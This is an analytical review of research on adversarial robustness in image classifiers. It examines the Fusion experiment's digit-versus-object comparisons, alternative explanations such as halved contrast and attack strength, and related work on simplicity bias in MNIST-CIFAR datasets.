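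The result is different when the scores are compared as ratios. The MNIST score is 4.1 times the CIFAR-10 score, and the Fusion digit score is 3.5 times the Fusion object score, so most of the advantage seems to remain when the images match. Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because both tasks have lower scores on Fusion images than on their own source images. The ResNet50 score falls by 0.276 from MNIST to the Fusion digit task, falls by another 0.212 from there to the Fusion object task, and then rises by 0.054 on CIFAR-10, where the photographs have no digit in them.

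The experiment therefore supports the researchers' claim that both factors can matter, but it gives no meaningful percentage for either.

### Exceptions early in training

Most of the exceptions occurred at the first epoch. At that point, ResNet50 showed no significant difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, or between MNIST and Fusion digits. The two Fusion tasks did not differ significantly with LeNet (0.173 for digits, 0.181 for objects) or with ResNet50 (0.252 and 0.243). Only the one-hidden-layer network showed the task effect from the start. From the tenth epoch on, digit networks scored at least 2.7 times as high as object networks at every measured point.

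Scores after the first epoch also varied widely between runs. For LeNet on Fusion objects, the standard deviation was 0.195, larger than the mean. Kunhardt and colleagues think this is probably because they avoided repeating any Fusion image. But no network sees a training image twice in its first epoch on any dataset, so the lack of repeats can't explain why some Fusion conditions varied more than plain MNIST. It seems more likely that a few networks had not yet learned anything. A network that gives every image the same label has R = 1, and one such network among 20 would produce a standard deviation of about 0.19 here.

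The difference between CIFAR-10 and Fusion objects is less dependable than the others. LeNet and ResNet50 showed no significant difference after 1 epoch or after 50. After 100 epochs, the ResNet50 scores were still close, at 0.076 for CIFAR-10 and 0.070 for Fusion objects. During the last 25 epochs, the CIFAR-10 score nearly doubled to 0.139, while the Fusion score rose only to 0.084. The gap might therefore have been much smaller if training had stopped slightly earlier.

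Longer training made the one-hidden-layer network more robust on digits and less robust on objects. Between the first epoch and the last, its robustness score rose from 0.113 to 0.150 on Fusion digits but fell from 0.053 to 0.023 on Fusion objects, barely above the 0.021 of a network that fails at the smallest attack. Its scores on the source datasets changed in the same directions, rising from 0.272 to 0.313 on MNIST and falling from 0.087 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10.

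### Does robustness carry over from one dataset to another?

Kunhardt and colleagues also tested whether a network keeps some of the robustness or weakness it acquired on an earlier dataset. They took the networks they had fully trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them on MNIST, and did the reverse with the MNIST networks, so the first dataset served as pretraining. The table compares their final scores on the second dataset with those of networks trained on that dataset alone.

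| Architecture | MNIST only | CIFAR-10, then MNIST | CIFAR-10 only | MNIST, then CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.503 | 0.097 | 0.109 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.569 | 0.139 | 0.115 |
| One hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.321 | 0.034 | 0.032 |

The effects were small and differed between architectures. Starting on CIFAR-10 made LeNet slightly less robust on MNIST, and starting on MNIST made it slightly more robust on CIFAR-10, as one might expect if robustness carries over. The researchers call this "visual hysteresis", after the term for a system's state depending on its history. The one-hidden-layer network ended up with the opposite pattern. For ResNet50, pretraining on CIFAR-10 made no significant difference to the final MNIST score, and pretraining on MNIST lowered the CIFAR-10 score.

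Some effects of pretraining were much larger earlier in training. After one epoch on MNIST, LeNet scored 0.249 if it had been pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 0.438 if it had started from random weights. By the end of training, this difference had shrunk from 0.189 to 0.017. In the one-hidden-layer network, CIFAR-10 pretraining lowered the MNIST score at first but raised it by epoch 150. The second dataset affected robustness far more than the first. In every architecture and at every point the researchers measured, networks trained second on MNIST were more robust than those trained second on CIFAR-10.

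Kunhardt and colleagues found it counterintuitive that learning objects first didn't generally help with digits, since people seem to build their recognition of written symbols on what they have learned from objects. They don't explain the differences between architectures and say that the findings need further investigation. A pretrained network has also trained for twice as long in total, so some of the small differences may come from the extra training rather than from the first dataset's content.

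Pretraining also brings back the problem that the Fusion images were meant to solve, because moving from CIFAR-10 to MNIST changes both the images and the task. Training a network on Fusion digits and then on Fusion objects would change only the task, but Kunhardt and colleagues report no such test.

The choice of pretraining images had a clearer benefit in a related experiment. Kong and Norcia (2021), in *Are Models Trained on Temporally-Continuous Data Streams More Adversarially Robust?*, pretrained models on SAYCam, a collection of video recorded from the perspective of infants. On a task with 26 classes, these models were more robust than models pretrained on ImageNet. However, the test images were also frames from SAYCam, so the benefit might come from pretraining on images very similar to the test images and not from anything special about what infants see.

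### Stated limits and later work

The researchers used only FGSM, which they acknowledge is not a strong attack. They chose it over PGD because it already fooled their networks and takes less computing, so they could train and attack more networks. They also argued that strong attacks are less necessary when nobody is proposing a defence. A weak attack can make a bad defence look good, but here every network was undefended and faced the same attack. They left it to future work to test whether the results hold under PGD or under attacks that don't use gradients. They expected that a stronger attack might make the differences larger.

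The researchers also say that they have "only scratched the surface", since they used one pair of datasets and one kind of training. They suggest trying textures and scenes, and networks that learn without labels. The experiment was not designed to show which features of the images or the task are responsible for the results.

No later paper appears to have repeated the Fusion experiment or extended its design. Kunhardt and colleagues released it in February 2021 as a memo of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, an MIT-based research centre, and it seems to have had little influence on work about data and robustness. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affects adversarial robustness but does not cite the Fusion paper. This may be only because the review drew on papers from leading venues.

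Their survey does describe the gap that the Fusion design is meant to fill. Most of the papers they reviewed analyse one property of the data at a time, although many properties are hard to change separately. For example, reducing the number of features in a dataset also leaves fewer features for telling the classes apart. In another case where only the labels change, Xiong and colleagues report that finer labels, such as "cat" and "dog" in place of "animal", may make a network more robust.

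*Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification* (2021) also tested robustness using FGSM, with values of ε up to 0.3. The experimenters trained networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images but varied the form of the label the network had to produce, in some cases replacing a simple category with a large grid of numbers. Networks trained with grids of random numbers resisted the attacks well, while those trained with constant grids did worse than those trained with any other high-dimensional label. The images and classes stayed the same, so the form of a label can affect how easily an attacker fools the network. This supports the general claim that robustness depends on more than the images, but it leaves open whether digits are inherently safer to classify than objects.

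## What else could explain the Fusion results?

Kunhardt and colleagues inferred from the Fusion experiment that both the task and the image distribution affect robustness. But averaging a digit with a photograph halves the contrast of both, and the researchers attacked the blends as strongly as the originals. Many of the object networks also scored so low that the robustness score R may no longer have measured robustness well. The digits and photographs also differ in ways other than their subject matter.

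### Halved contrast, unchanged attack

A linear classifier with two classes is the simplest case in which to see why contrast matters. It multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight, adds a constant b, and picks the class by the sign of the total, w·x + b. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight shifts the total by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary between the classes is therefore

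ε_min = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

If the total is 40 and the absolute weights add up to 200, the attacker needs ε = 0.2.

Suppose the classifier reads digits in Fusion images and ignores the photographs, so that w·C is the same for every photograph C. The constant b can cancel that amount, which leaves a total half as large as on the plain digit, 20 instead of 40. Since ‖w‖₁ is still 200, the attacker needs only ε = 0.1. Larger weights would not make the classifier more robust, because doubling them doubles both the total and ‖w‖₁.

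The same halving can occur in a deep network. If a network classifies plain MNIST digits, doubling its first-layer weights makes it give the same answers on those digits at half contrast. Changing a pixel by ε then has the same effect as changing it by 2ε did before. Training may produce a better or worse network than this one, and a Fusion image also contains a photograph that can interfere.

Networks do seem to come close to ignoring what doesn't predict the label. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes. The median distance to the boundary was 2.50 along that dimension and 12.36 when the perturbation had to avoid it. So the network was much less sensitive to the irrelevant dimensions, but it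 didn't ignore them completely.

### How much of the fall could contrast explain?

Kunhardt and colleagues did not estimate this, but their scores make a rough calculation possible. Assume that halved contrast is the only thing that changes between MNIST and the Fusion digit task. A Fusion network's accuracy at ε is then an MNIST network's accuracy at 2ε:

f_Fusion(ε) = f_MNIST(2ε)

As ε runs from 0 to 0.3, 2ε runs from 0 to 0.6. Putting this into the definition of R gives

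R_Fusion = ½R_MNIST + ½T

where T is the MNIST network's average accuracy between ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.6, divided by its clean accuracy. The experiment stopped at 0.3, so T is unknown. It can't be negative, however, so contrast alone can't push the Fusion score below half the MNIST score.

The table shows two cases. In the first, accuracy is zero beyond 0.3, so T = 0. In the second, accuracy settles at the guessing level of 10%. With a clean accuracy of 99% for all three architectures, T is then about 0.101.

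| Architecture | MNIST | Predicted, 0% beyond 0.3 | Predicted, 10% beyond 0.3 | Fusion digits, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.260 | 0.311 | 0.239 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.286 | 0.337 | 0.296 |
| One hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.207 | 0.150 |

Contrast could explain most of the fall from MNIST to Fusion in both cases. In the first case, it accounts for 93% of the fall with LeNet, 96% with one hidden layer, and slightly more than 100% with ResNet50. In the second, it accounts for 75%, 65% and 85%, respectively.

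Contrast probably doesn't explain everything. LeNet's score is 0.021 below the lowest value that contrast alone could produce, which is far more than the variation between runs. The one-hidden-layer network's score is only 0.006 too low, which might be an error from the trapezoid rule. ResNet50 fits the contrast explanation exactly if T is about 0.02. That seems low, since a straight-line curve with R = 0.572 would still be at 14% of clean accuracy at ε = 0.3.

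The pattern is also fairly stable over training. From the tenth epoch on, the Fusion digit score was between 0.41 and 0.52 times the MNIST score at every point Kunhardt and colleagues measured, usually a little under half. The photograph therefore seems to lower the score somewhat beyond the effect of weakening the digit, but this additional effect could be small.

*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) provides direct evidence that lower contrast makes trained networks easier to fool. Pan and Zufelt trained separate MNIST networks at half, normal and double contrast. Clean accuracy barely changed, at 97.97% for half contrast and 98.34% for normal. But under attack at ε = 2/255, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others, and the gap reached 33 points under FGSM at ε = 16/255. Their CIFAR-10 results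 mostly showed the same pattern.

The experiment tested ε only up to about 0.06, which covers the first fifth of the range used for Fusion. It also shows that more contrast isn't always better, since doubling it helped at the smallest ε but hurt at the largest in several CIFAR-10 cases.

### Scores below the guessing level

ResNet50 had a clean accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10, so if an attack reduced it to guessing, at 10% accuracy, it would score 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. It scored barely higher, at 0.139. The other five average scores for object recognition, on CIFAR-10 and Fusion images, range from 0.023 to 0.097. The score for guessing is higher for a network with lower clean accuracy (0.2 if clean accuracy is 50%), so the less accurate networks probably fell even further below the score they would get by guessing.

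Scores can fall this low because an attack removes information and also pushes the network towards a particular wrong answer. A network that is reliably wrong scores lower than one that guesses. This makes R hard to interpret when it is very low.

Imagined side by side, two hypothetical networks are both 80% accurate on clean images, 20% at ε = 0.0125, and 0% at ε = 0.025 and 0.05. The first stays at 0% for all larger perturbations and scores 0.031. The second returns to 10% at ε = 0.1, stays there, and scores 0.125. Both fail equally badly under small attacks, but the second score is four times the first, entirely because of lucky answers on badly damaged images.

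Rebounds of this kind occurred in some CIFAR-10 curves and could even explain the late rise in ResNet50's CIFAR-10 score. The ranking of CIFAR-10 above Fusion objects is therefore weak evidence that adding a digit makes object recognition less robust. Halved contrast could also produce this ranking. Half the CIFAR-10 score is 0.049 for LeNet, 0.069 for ResNet50 and 0.017 for the network with one hidden layer. The Fusion object scores are all slightly higher than these values, which is consistent with the contrast formula.

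This problem cannot fully explain the difference between the two Fusion tasks. With ResNet50, digit networks scored 0.296 and object networks 0.084, and raising the object score to its guessing level would still leave a wide gap. The ratios are less trustworthy. Digit networks with one hidden layer scored 6.5 times as high as object networks, but that ratio is calculated by dividing by a very small object score, 0.023.

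### A weak attack over a wide range

FGSM takes a single large step, which works well if the loss changes at a nearly constant rate along that step and less well if the rate varies. The Fusion experiment used the same attack on every network, but the attack can be weaker on one dataset than on another.

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) compares networks with guaranteed robustness to undefended ones. At ε = 0.1, an undefended network for MNIST digits had an error rate of 50.01% under FGSM and 81.68% under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the rates were 77.98% and 81.85%. FGSM therefore made the digit network look much more robust than the clothing network, while PGD fooled them about equally often.

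If the Fusion networks behave similarly, PGD would lower the digit scores a lot but the object scores only a little, because the object scores are already low. Kunhardt and colleagues expected that a stronger attack might widen the differences, but it could just as well narrow them.

Undefended networks also have curved decision boundaries, on which a single step is least reliable. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the boundaries around CIFAR-10 images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, and the training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did. None of the Fusion networks had adversarial training, so the linear formula for ε_min is only a guide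 to their behaviour. The argument about doubling the first layer's weights doesn't depend on flat boundaries.

The range of ε is another problem. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) calls 8/255 a common choice, but only two of the eight non-zero values in the Fusion experiment are below it. The score for objects therefore depends mostly on perturbations that few researchers would use on such photographs.

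Some of these perturbations are so large that no classifier could resist them on every image. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class, using the difference at the pixel that differs most. The smallest distance was 0.212 in CIFAR-10 and 0.737 in MNIST. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.106 can make the two closest CIFAR-10 images identical, so no classifier could label both correctly. The corresponding limit for MNIST is about 0.37, which is outside the range that Kunhardt and colleagues tested.

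Blending both images of a pair with the same partner halves these limits, to about 0.18 for digits and 0.05 for objects. The limits apply only to the closest pairs, and most images are further apart. Still, an ε of 0.3 is a much more extreme test of object recognition than of digit recognition, whether or not the images are blended.

### Strokes and soft pixels

The two Fusion tasks are matched on whole-image statistics, but within each image, hard-edged white strokes indicate the digit label and much softer variations indicate the object label.

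A stroke raises a pixel by 0.5, while the photograph's red channel has a standard deviation of only about 0.12. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can darken the stroke and lighten its surroundings, which shrinks the difference between them from 0.5 to 0.3 but leaves the digit clearly visible. The same attacker can reduce a typical deviation in the photograph from 0.12 to 0.02. A digit network could therefore be more robust simply because it relies on larger pixel differences, regardless of what they depict.

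Experiments that alter one dataset's pixels but keep its labels show how large such effects can be. Ding and colleagues made MNIST less binary by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the brighter of the average and the original. The strokes stay fully white but gain a grey halo, which is wider when the averaging window is larger. On CIFAR-10 they varied p in their saturation formula, where p = 2 gives the original image. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.52 at p = 1, which is closer to grey, and about 0.72 at p = 4, which is further from it.

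They trained ordinary networks on each version to measure clean accuracy. They also trained networks adversarially on each version to measure accuracy under PGD attacks, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
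| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, so the altered images were about as easy to classify as the originals. Accuracy under attack, however, changes by 15 points on MNIST and 45 on CIFAR-10. The smoothed digits still run from black to white, so a change in the range of pixel values can't explain the lower robustness.

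Ding and colleagues tested one of two simple explanations by changing the limits on pixel values. A white pixel can't get any whiter, so an attacker has less freedom on black-and-white images, and blending would restore some of that freedom by moving pixels away from the limits. But when they let the PGD attack push pixels beyond black and white, accuracy fell only from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original CIFAR-10 images and from 98.1% to 96.1% on rounded MNIST.

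They also tested the effect of the distance between classes, by lowering the contrast of original and rounded MNIST until the classes were as close together as in smoothed MNIST. At one such distance, accuracy under attack was 89.6% for the smoothed digits, 94.9% for the original digits and 98.5% for the rounded digits, so distance alone doesn't determine robustness.

This second test also limits the contrast explanation. The rounded digits had lost 21% of their contrast, apparently without harm. Black and white were still 0.79 apart, and an attacker with ε = 0.3 can narrow that gap by at most 0.6. At half contrast they would be only 0.5 apart, and the attacker could close the gap completely. For an adversarially trained network, losing contrast may therefore do little harm up to a threshold and much more beyond it. The rule f_Fusion(ε) = f_MNIST(2ε) allows for this, because accuracy may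 stay flat as ε grows and then drop sharply.

Another comparison by Ding and colleagues bears on whether objects are harder to classify robustly than digits. They ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, which turned the pictures of clothes into black-and-white outlines but left the labels unchanged. Outlines contain less information, and the clean accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 92.7% to 88.3%. But the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. The task was arguably harder, yet these networks became much more robust once the pixels resembled those of MNIST.

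Digit recognition can also be fragile. The digits in SVHN come from photographs of house numbers. In *Provable defenses*, attacks with ε = 0.01 raised an undefended network's error rate on SVHN from 16.01% to 62.21% under FGSM and 83.43% under PGD. House numbers vary in font, colour and background, so they are harder to read than MNIST digits even without an attack. Still, robust digit recognition seems to be a feature of MNIST more than of digits in general.

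These results make it less likely that changing the labels changed robustness on Fusion images for the reason Kunhardt and colleagues suggested, that digits depend heavily on shape and vary less in appearance. They don't refute the change itself, and low variation within classes could still contribute to it. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared three sets of images with the same image size and number of classes, and found that networks were more robust where the distance between classes was larger relative to the distance within them. A digit's strong strokes and its consistent shape would both raise that ratio, so the Fusion experiment can't separate their effects.

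### Where in the spectrum is the label?

Digit and object labels may also depend on different spatial frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that fools a network when the attacker may use only a narrow band of frequencies. MNIST networks were easy to fool with low frequencies and very hard to fool with high ones. For CIFAR-10 networks, the size of the required perturbation varied much less with frequency.

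To check that this came from the images and not from the networks, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image. The MNIST networks' vulnerability largely moved with the information, from low frequencies to high. They then removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 and trained a new network on the filtered images. This network was very hard to fool with high-frequency changes, and its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images dropped by only about 3 points. A network trained on the ordinary images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly.

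They concluded that networks create boundaries only where they find features that help predict the label. This plausibly explains the task effect in Fusion. An object network would use both fine detail and broad shapes, so an attacker can exploit both. A digit network would mostly use broad shapes, so the photograph's fine detail would have little effect on its output.

It is less clear which frequencies an attack uses. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that attacked and natural images differ mainly in the middle and high frequencies, in convolutional networks and vision transformers alike. However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations made during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency. The frequency explanation for the Fusion results needs to be tested separately.

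Image size can't explain the Fusion results, because all the networks received 32 × 32 images in three colours. It does matter in other experiments. Pan and Zufelt found that undefended MNIST networks were generally more robust on smaller images, but CIFAR-100 networks did best at the original size, perhaps because shrinking the photographs destroyed useful detail. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also reports that networks became easier to fool as resolution rose, but leaves open whether the images or the architectures are responsible.

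### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest control needs no new networks. If halved contrast explains the fall in digit robustness, accuracy on Fusion digits at ε = 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 should equal accuracy on MNIST at twice those values, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Kunhardt and colleagues measured accuracy at all these points. Likewise, the score R for Fusion digits from ε = 0 to 0.15 should equal R for MNIST from 0 to 0.3, whatever the value of the unknown T. Any shortfall on Fusion digits would be due to the photograph itself.

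A second control is to blend each digit with mid-grey, F = 0.5M + 0.25. The resulting images have the same digit contrast as Fusion images and roughly the same brightness, but contain no photograph. Comparing networks trained on these images with MNIST networks would show the effect of contrast, and comparing them with Fusion digit networks would show the effect of the photograph. Photographs blended with mid-grey would do the same for the object task.

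Varying α would test whether stroke contrast explains why digit networks are more robust than object networks. If a network ignores the other source, the smallest perturbation that fools it should be proportional to α for digits and to 1 − α for objects. At α = 0.2, a stroke raises a pixel by 0.2, which is about one standard deviation of the photograph's red channel after scaling by 0.8. Stroke contrast would be a poor explanation if digit networks were still much more robust at this α, and a good one if object networks were more robust. Clean accuracy would also need to be measured, because fainter digits are harder to read.

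One advantage of blended images is that researchers can adjust the strength of the evidence. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes that it is difficult to adjust how separable features are in real data, and uses artificial two-dimensional data instead. In a blended set, changing α adjusts the strength of each source while keeping the pictures recognisable, but strengthening one source weakens the other.

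Strokes and photographs differ in more than contrast, so researchers would also need to change the source images. They could replace the photographs with outlines of objects, remove the photographs' high frequencies before blending, or replace the MNIST digits with photographed house numbers. If models still did better on digits than on objects when both had the same kind of pixels, the evidence that the task itself has an effect would be much stronger.

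All of these comparisons should use PGD as well as FGSM. For objects, most of the tested values of ε should be below 8/255, where accuracy is still above chance and differences can show up in R.

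## What do models learn when two cues compete?

When either of two cues is enough to predict the label, a network may learn only one of them. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a ResNet on Textured shiftMNIST, where background textures match the digit classes in training but are random at test time. The ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 87.83% of the test images. A network that relied only on texture would misclassify about 90%, since a random texture matches the digit one time in ten. The ResNet therefore depended almost entirely on texture.

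In another version, Binary shiftMNIST, the extra cue is a single pixel on the left edge of the image, whose position indicates the digit class. The test images are ordinary digits without this pixel. The ResNet's error rate rose from 0% to 73.80%. Since the test images contain no misleading cue, the errors show that the network had not learned to recognize digits well enough to classify them without the pixel.

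### Why a network stops at one cue

Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimize. For each image, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The slope of the loss with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. At the start of training on ten classes, p is about 0.1, so the slope has size 0.9. Once texture alone has raised p to 0.99, the size falls to 0.01, and further training on that image does very little to teach the network about the digit.

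They tested a remedy on an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which a program can recompute the image exactly. Ten of these numbers serve as the class scores. Ordinary training ignores the others, even though they may contain plenty of information about the label. The modified loss adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from these leftover numbers:

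loss = −log p(y | class scores) + log q(y | leftover numbers)

Here y is the correct label, and q is the probability that the second classifier assigns to it. The second classifier learns to raise q, while the network learns to lower it. To lower q, the network has to remove information about the label from the leftover numbers. Because an invertible network can't discard information, it has to move that information into the class scores.

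Replacing the ordinary loss with the modified one lowered the invertible network's error rate from 73.71% to 59.99% on randomly paired textures, and from 57.09% to 34.73% when the telltale pixel was missing. Jacobsen and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about how the test images differ, the class scores keep all the information about the label if the leftover numbers contain none. In practice, training only approximates that condition, which may be why most answers on the randomly paired textures were still wrong.

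The shape of the loss explains why a network might stop after learning one cue. It doesn't explain why that cue was the texture.

### A digit above a vehicle

The MNIST-CIFAR set of Shah and colleagues stacks a zero above an automobile or a one above a truck. It is a cleaner test in one respect, because neither source image covers or dims the other. To find out which half a trained network uses, the researchers randomised one half at a time. They kept the photograph and label of each test image but replaced the digit with one drawn at random from both classes. Then they kept the digit and label and replaced the photograph in the same way.

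A network that uses only the digit should fall to 50% accuracy when the digits are random and lose no accuracy when the photographs are random. Both tests are necessary because a network that combines the two cues could do just as badly with random digits, but it would also lose accuracy with random photographs.

Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They measured AUC, which summarises how well a network's scores separate the two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All four networks still had an AUC of 1.00 when the photographs were random, but it fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digits were random. Replacing automobiles and trucks with other pairs of classes, such as airplanes and ships, gave the same result. The distribution of the networks' raw scores also barely changed when the photographs were random, so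 a truck under a zero did not make a network less confident that the image belonged with the automobiles.

GoogLeNet could learn to tell automobiles from trucks, reaching 95.4% accuracy when the images had no digits. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) also supports the finding, reporting about 48% accuracy with random digits and 99.9% with random photographs. A training penalty meant to favour simpler functions made no difference.

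Dependence on one cue also affects adversarial robustness. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many images. When Shah and colleagues computed one for DenseNet121, 99.3% of it fell on the digit half. They argue that a network that combined many cues would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to change most of them. Suppose a classifier averages 50 cues, each with a value of 1 or −1. Bringing the average to zero by shifting every cue equally takes a total change of √50, or about 7, measured as a straight-line distance. If the classifier uses only one cue, a change of 1 is enough.

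Two standard remedies, adversarial training and combining several separately trained networks, helped somewhat, but the resulting models still ignored the more complex cues.

### What makes a cue simple?

Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. They define a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that cue alone. If one class lies to the left of zero on a line and the other to the right, a single cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four cuts. The banded cue is therefore more complex, although both cues allow perfect accuracy.

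In a small artificial case, a network with one hidden layer provably gives more weight to the simpler cue. Each data point has d coordinates. One coordinate separates the two classes with a single cut, another arranges them in three alternating bands, and the rest are noise. After a few steps of training, the weights on the single-cut coordinate are larger than those on the banded one by a factor of roughly √d. The proof also covers cases where the classes are much closer together on the single-cut coordinate than on the banded one, so the result isn't just due to a larger gap between the classes.

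Experiments on similar data gave the same result for several types of network. In one experiment, a network could use one single-cut cue or any of 249 banded cues, and it used only the single-cut cue.

Simplicity is a less certain explanation for the MNIST-CIFAR result. Shah and colleagues don't count the straight pieces in the decision boundary for digits or vehicles. They treat the digits as the single-cut cue and the vehicles as the banded one by analogy. That is reasonable, because a linear classifier can separate zeros from ones, but the digits also have much higher contrast and vary less in appearance, and either difference could explain the result. MNIST-CIFAR can't separate these explanations any better than the Fusion dataset can. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias all depended on carefully controlled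 datasets, and proposes a frequency-based measure instead.

### Is the ignored cue still in the network?

Randomising one source shows what a network's answers depend on, but the network may also contain information that doesn't affect those answers. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls MNIST-CIFAR the standard test for simplicity bias, but suggests a better way to check what a network has learned. The researcher trains a new classifier on the network's features, using images with random digits. The digits can't help this classifier, so it can succeed only if the features contain information about the photographs.

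In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) put zeros and ones above images of other digits (7 or 9), clothes (coat or dress) or vehicles (car or truck). The lower image always determined the label, and the upper digit agreed with it in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images, depending on the set. They trained a ResNet-20 on each set, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on images in which all four combinations of upper and lower class were equally common.

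They measured accuracy on the combination the network handled worst. With perfect correlation, the original networks scored 0%, because they followed the upper digit even when it was wrong. With 99% or 95% correlation, retraining the last layer brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on the lower images alone. These networks had learned a lot about the lower image, and the main problem was how the last layer weighted it.

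The result for perfect correlation is less encouraging, as a control experiment shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digits alone, then retrained the last layer to classify the lower images. Accuracy reached 92.5% for the other digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles, although these networks had never trained on any lower images. Filters that detect strokes evidently transfer quite well to clothes but rather badly to vehicles. A network trained on perfectly correlated pairs did about as well as this control on clothes and vehicles, so there is no evidence that it learned anything about vehicles beyond what it would have learned from digits. It did clearly better only on the other digits, with 99% accuracy.

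*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeatedly tested a network's last-layer features while it trained on MNIST-CIFAR. The results suggested that the network may lose useful random features it had at the start. However, its accuracy on images that broke the correlation did not fall when training used no regularisation.

If the network never learned the ignored cue, retraining the last layer can't recover it, so the first round of training has to change. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) uses an idea related to the modified loss for shiftMNIST. It adds a penalty when the network's features can't be reconstructed from its output. On a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, this made the network use the photographs as well as the digits.

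In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) blocked the easy cue without identifying it for the network. The method trains a small network on MNIST-CIFAR and finds the three input directions that each layer's weights amplify most. It then trains a new network from scratch that can't use those directions, and repeats this, blocking more directions each time. To measure reliance on each cue, Yunis swapped the digit or the vehicle for one of the opposite class. In the first round, swapping the digits raised the error rate to almost 100%, and swapping the vehicles made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced an error rate of more than 70%.

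With blocking, accuracy on ordinary test images fell as the networks came to depend on the harder cue. Blocking also taught the networks less about vehicles than the swap test might suggest. A linear classifier trained on their middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points on the late figure. Blocking failed on larger networks. Muon, a recent optimiser that is supposed to make better use of weaker directions, didn't help on MNIST-CIFAR either.

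### When the easy cue leaves some doubt

A network does use the harder cue if the easy one only narrows down the answer. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined the digit 1 with automobiles and cats from CIFAR-10, and another digit with trucks and dogs. The labels were the four CIFAR-10 classes, so the digit alone could not determine the label.

At test time, Du combined every digit with every class. When the digit was a 1, the network labeled 99.73% of the images automobile or cat, the two classes paired with that digit in training. When the photograph showed a dog, the network labeled it "cat" 99.00% of the time. So the network seems to work like a decision tree, in which the digit narrows the options to two labels and the photograph determines which of them is chosen. Its overall accuracy was 49.24%, because half of the test images had a digit that ruled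 out the correct label.

The network still correctly distinguished vehicles from animals in 96.83% of the images. Du interprets this as knowledge at a higher level of abstraction. A simpler explanation is that each digit was paired with one vehicle and one animal, so the network only had to learn this distinction and not, for example, how to tell an automobile from a truck.

Results from retraining the last layer support that explanation. The table shows Du's figures and how often the network chose the correct class when it got the broad category right.

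| Network | Correct class | Correct category | Correct class, given the correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with paired digits | 49.24% | 96.83% | 51% |
| The same, last layer retrained | 68.12% | 97.55% | 70% |
| Trained on photographs only | 87.75% | 98.30% | 89% |

Retraining recovered only about half of the missing ability to tell automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs. As in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with perfect correlation, some information that a network doesn't need seems never to reach its final features.

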